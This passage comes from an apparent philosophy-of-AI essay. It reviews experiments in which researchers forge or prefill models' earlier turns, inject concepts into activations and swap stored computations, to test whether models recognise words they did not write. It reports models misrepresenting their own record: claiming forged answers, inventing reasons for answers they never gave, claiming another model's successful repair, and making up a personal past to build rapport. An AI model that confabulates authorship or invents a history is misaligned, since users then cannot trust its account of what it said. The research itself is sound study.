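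The sceptic can point out that the lying seller has other beliefs. His case shows that someone can be committed to a particular claim without believing it, but not that something with no beliefs can be committed to anything. If only believers can make commitments, internal states like those that Mendozza and Søgaard found would help a model meet that requirement even if it always gave way. They wouldn't meet Butlin and Viebahn's requirement, because a model could represent every truth about multiplication and still have nothing to lose.

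## Whether models can tell their own earlier words from forged ones

The sceptic and the defender who appeals to lack of access disagree about what it means when a model accepts a forged claim, but both assume that the model can't tell its own earlier words from words someone else has put under its label. If it can, the sceptic's argument loses a premise, and the defender may no longer be able to explain the model's acceptance by its lack of access.

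### Forging a preference

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell their own words from forged ones mainly with trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. On a serious subject, a model that rejects a forged statement might only be objecting to its content, but a model has little reason to object to a stated preference for blockbuster games.

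The researchers first had to find out what each model would normally answer. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and the researchers kept a question in a model's test only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 of them. For example, it consistently chose indie games over blockbusters, so the researchers could forge an answer favouring blockbusters and know that it went against the model's usual preference.

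In the version closest to a forged "17 × 24 = 398", the researchers placed a complete answer praising blockbuster games in the transcript under the model's label. The user then said "Got it" and asked for one final answer. In two other versions, the researchers wrote only the opening of the model's reply or of its reasoning, and let the model continue.

*Resistance* and *detection* were scored separately. A model showed resistance if its final answer moved away from the forged position, and detection if, when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own, it said that some was not. Resistance corresponds closely to declining to endorse the forged answer, and detection to declining authorship of it.

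Opus 4.5 detected 9% of the complete forged answers that opposed its preference, 34% of the forged reasoning and 35% of the forged openings. It never disowned text it had written. The figure for reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to show the reasoning as visible text between tags, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces in reply to a casual question. It cited odd structure of this kind in 97% of its explanations for suspecting forged reasoning.

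For the complete forged answers, the two scores combine as follows. Two of the figures come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

| | Accepted authorship | Denied authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the forged preference | about 63% | 4% |
| Returned to its own preference | 28% | about 5% |

The strong form of the sceptical argument rests on the premise that models accept forged claims as their own just as readily as real ones. Opus 4.5 accepted 100% of its real answers and 91% of the forged ones, so the premise as worded is false for this model, though a sceptic could fairly weaken it to "almost as readily".

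The 91% figure depends on how the researchers asked the question. In the standard version, the model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, or when the question included an explanation of how people insert text, its balanced accuracy on these forgeries rose from near 50% to around 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real text that a model recognizes as its own and the share of forged text that it rejects, so a model that always answers "me" scores 50%.

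The forged answers were also unusually hard to spot because Opus 4.5 had written them itself, in separate conversations, after the researchers told it which side to take. "Me" is therefore not an absurd answer. The case resembles Marsili's debater, who argues on request that eating children is commendable. The debater did say those words, but quoting them later as the debater's opinion would misrepresent what happened.

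Models differed widely in how well they detected forgeries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the forged reasoning and 66% of the forged openings, though on a different selection of questions, and it occasionally disowned its own text. Four of the eight models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost none of the forgeries. In a further test, the researchers had the forgeries rewritten in pirate dialect. Sonnet 4.5 disowned nearly all of these, while DeepSeek V3 accepted practically every one of more than 2,000 as its own. Some models may have taken the dialect as a cue to role-play, but DeepSeek V3 did hardly better with forgeries written entirely in capitals.

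So the shared assumption is roughly right about some models and wrong about others. All eight models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and Zhang challenged.

### Going back without saying so

In 28% of the trials with a complete forged answer recommending blockbusters, Opus 4.5 then chose indie games and said that every earlier word was its own. By that account, it had recommended blockbusters and changed its mind one message later, although nobody had objected.

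Wang and colleagues had another model sort the replies in which Opus 4.5 went back to its preference. Just over half gave the preferred answer without mentioning the forged one. About a fifth referred to the earlier answer explicitly, and some of these treated it as the model's own mistake. After a forged answer in favour of open-plan offices, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Opus 4.5 had never given that first answer, so the retraction is void in Caponetto's terms, and the motive is invented.

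On a smaller set of weightier questions, some about everyday morality, Opus 4.5 went back to its own view far more often than on the trivial ones, but again it almost never suggested that somebody else had written the answer it was rejecting. In one conversation, the forged answer condemned waking a niece for school because it would disrupt her sleep. Opus 4.5 replied that waking her was perfectly acceptable and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

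A sceptic about the model's commitments can point to these silent returns. A speaker who accepts having recommended blockbusters ought to withdraw that recommendation before making the opposite one, or at least acknowledge the change. Opus 4.5 accepted authorship, but this often had no visible effect on what it said next. Someone using the transcript to track the model's commitment store would find both recommendations in it and no withdrawal.

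The defender can reply that the store is wrong, since Opus 4.5 never recommended blockbusters and had nothing to withdraw. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 then claimed the recommendation as its own. The returns do count against the idea that a model has no position beyond the text in front of it, because a system that only continued from the last text under its label would have stayed with blockbusters every time.

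The returns are therefore evidence of a stable preference, but much weaker evidence that the model keeps track of what it has said. Opus 4.5 moved away from the earlier answer only about 1% of the time when that answer was genuine, compared with about a third of the time when it was forged and opposed the model's preference. The genuine answers were also the ones the model preferred, so the researchers separated preference from loyalty to its own words by also forging answers that agreed with its preference. The odds that Opus 4.5 resisted a forged answer were about 32 times higher when the answer opposed its preference, while having another model rephrase the forgery made almost no difference. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by nearly five, and the direction of the argument affected detection much less.

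Opus 4.5 decided which statements to stand by mostly from their content, and decided whether they were its own partly from their style. The most informative test of commitment would be to ask for a final answer after the model really had chosen blockbusters. The experiment can't include that case, because the researchers kept only questions on which the model never made that choice. It is also normal to change one's mind about video games without formally retracting the earlier answer, and a request for "one final answer" invites this. A silent switch from 398 to 408 would be worse, because someone may already have acted on the first number.

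### "Did you mean to say that?"

A model that sometimes detects a forgery must be comparing it with something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models to find out what that is.

Lindsey gave models an ordinary sentence and asked which word came to mind. He filled in each model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

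He then repeated the exchange, but while the model was processing the original sentence, before "bread" appeared, he added the pattern associated with the concept of bread to its activations. The model now tended to answer that it had meant the word. In the examples from Claude Opus 4.1, it also made up a reason for thinking of bread, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made. Adding the same pattern later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended on its internal state before the word appeared, not simply on whether the bread pattern was active when he asked.

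Lindsey ran this test on 50 sentence-word pairs. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller effect. He used only one form of question, and he altered the activations in a way that does not occur in ordinary use. The pattern for "bread" may also have carried other meanings for the model. A random word is also far easier to disown than a well-argued preference for blockbusters. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable. Because different tests of introspection worked best at different layers, he suspects that the models use several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to observe themselves.

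*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up, measures a similar effect in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer for it with "Haggis is". Across five subjects, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% to the verdict that somebody had inserted the opening. The researchers then replaced the intermediate calculations the model had stored for the user's message with those from a message asking it to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth, chemical elements.

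In the opposite swap, the model freely chose a food, the researchers changed its stored calculations to represent haggis, and the model then wrongly said that its own answer had been inserted. They could produce this error in all eight subjects they tried, at least with the right timing.

These stored calculations come from the user's message, before the reply begins, so they can indicate what the model was about to say but don't record what it said. The model is therefore checking something like whether it would have said those words. People do this too when they have no memory to go on, as when someone reads an old letter and decides they could never have written it. The test is useful, but a model relying on it will accept a forgery that matches what it would have said anyway, and may reject a genuine answer that happened to be an unlikely choice.

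This partly supports the defence from lack of access, because even a model that detects forgeries has no memory of writing anything. But it weakens the defence for forged turns, because the model has evidence beyond the label about who wrote them.

A model can also react to a forgery without being able to report it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced "the" with an unrelated word every time one of 19 open models wrote it. All 19 became less certain about what to write next, but fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been switched. When a model did mention the odd word, it usually gave an innocent explanation. One model, asked how many days there are in a week, apologised for "Rowboat" in its answer and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

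The apology is like Copilot's, except that here the model could see the word it was apologising for. But Cetoli's method is rough. Most of the replies became incoherent, and any damaged text is harder to continue, so the loss of certainty doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the word as one it hadn't written. The test also included none of the leading commercial models.

### Claiming the work that succeeded

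If a model judges whether it wrote something by considering whether it would have written it, its opinion of its own abilities should affect its answer. Wang and colleagues found signs of this. They had six models each attempt 50 software repairs, later showed the models the transcripts, and asked whether the earlier messages were their own.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed successful repairs as their own more readily than failed ones. In one case, Gemini claimed a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with the program passing its test, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

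Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, classified nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful repairs. Its balanced accuracy rose from 54%, hardly better than chance, with the basic question to 86% when the question explained how insertion works and what signs to look for. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% with the basic question to 52% when the researchers asked it to reason about possible tampering first.

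Some of the correct answers had little to do with a model recognising its own writing. The testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. This was a sensible inference, but a reader who had never seen Opus 4.5's writing could have made it too.

Claiming the successes isn't irrational either. A good programmer with amnesia, shown one repair that works and one that doesn't, might reasonably guess that they wrote the one that works. But judging authorship by quality is close to useless for keeping track of commitments. People mostly need to hold a speaker to an earlier statement when it was wrong, and a speaker who judges this way will tend to disown those statements. A model that really had told the user 398 would be inclined to doubt that it had.

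Copilot seemed to have the opposite bias, since it accepted responsibility for a costly mistake it had no evidence of making. The difference may be that Wang and colleagues asked a neutral question about authorship, whereas Copilot's user had a complaint.

### Incapacity or habit

The failures so far could mean that models can't tell their own words from forged ones, or that they can but usually don't. The low rate of unprompted objections points towards the second. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took conversations from public collections and replaced one of the assistant's replies, usually with a reply from another model. When asked to rate how suspicious a reply was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply above an untouched one about 80% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 43% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But when only asked to continue the conversation, each of the 14 models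 mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

The tested models didn't write the untouched replies, so this measures whether a model can spot a reply that doesn't match the others. Opus 4.6 evidently detected much that it didn't mention. Most people reading a slightly uneven conversation wouldn't mention it either.

When the instructions for the video-game type of question warned Opus 4.5 that some of its earlier text might not be its own, detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But with the warning, Opus 4.5 also moved away from its genuine earlier answers 12% of the time, up from 1%. So the improvement came partly from using information it had not been using before, and partly from becoming more likely to reject any earlier answer.

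In an experiment in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026), a model falsely claimed to have volunteered on a youth crisis line. It also invented pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother. The crisis line claim is the clearest evidence of habit, because no missing record could explain it.

Telling the model not to claim a personal past cut such inventions from 39% of turns to 1%, while an unrelated rule of the same kind made no difference. The setting also mattered, since the model invented almost nothing in an earlier trial where users relied on it for support but didn't invite it to share anything. Chen concludes that the model makes up these stories to deepen rapport.

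The effect of the instruction shows that the model could stop telling the stories. It doesn't quite show that the model had known all along that they were false, since it may only have avoided a type of sentence. But current chatbots generally say they are AI systems when asked, so it is hard to believe that this one lacked the information. Habit is a better explanation than ignorance, and it makes the fault look like one of character, because the model says what suits the conversation although it is in a position to know better.

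Opus 4.5 recognized forged turns more often when it had a warning or time to think, so some of its failures came from habit. But even then it missed many complete forged answers, and it had no memory it could use to tell which answers were its own.

### Reports about other sessions

None of these experiments covers users' reports about other sessions, such as "Last week you told me it was 398", and there appears to be no published experiment that directly tests how models respond to them. The evidence consists of single exchanges, such as the one with Copilot, the logged chats in which users referred to lost conversations, and the two replies about a story that a user missed.

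The results on forged turns don't carry over easily to reports about other sessions. A forged turn gives the model a full text, in a particular style, to compare with what it would have said, while a report gives it only a number and someone's claim. But the right response to a report is easier to find, because the model only has to say that it can't see other sessions. Chen's result suggests that a model that apologises for a reported 398 may be doing so out of habit, and that one line of instruction might largely stop it. However, inventing a childhood and accepting an accusation could have quite different causes.

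A proper test would pair true reports of a model's past answers with invented ones in the same wording, and would let the model search its past chats. If the model could look up last week's conversation and still apologised as readily for an answer it never gave as for one it did, the sceptic would have the evidence needed to argue that it holds no commitments.
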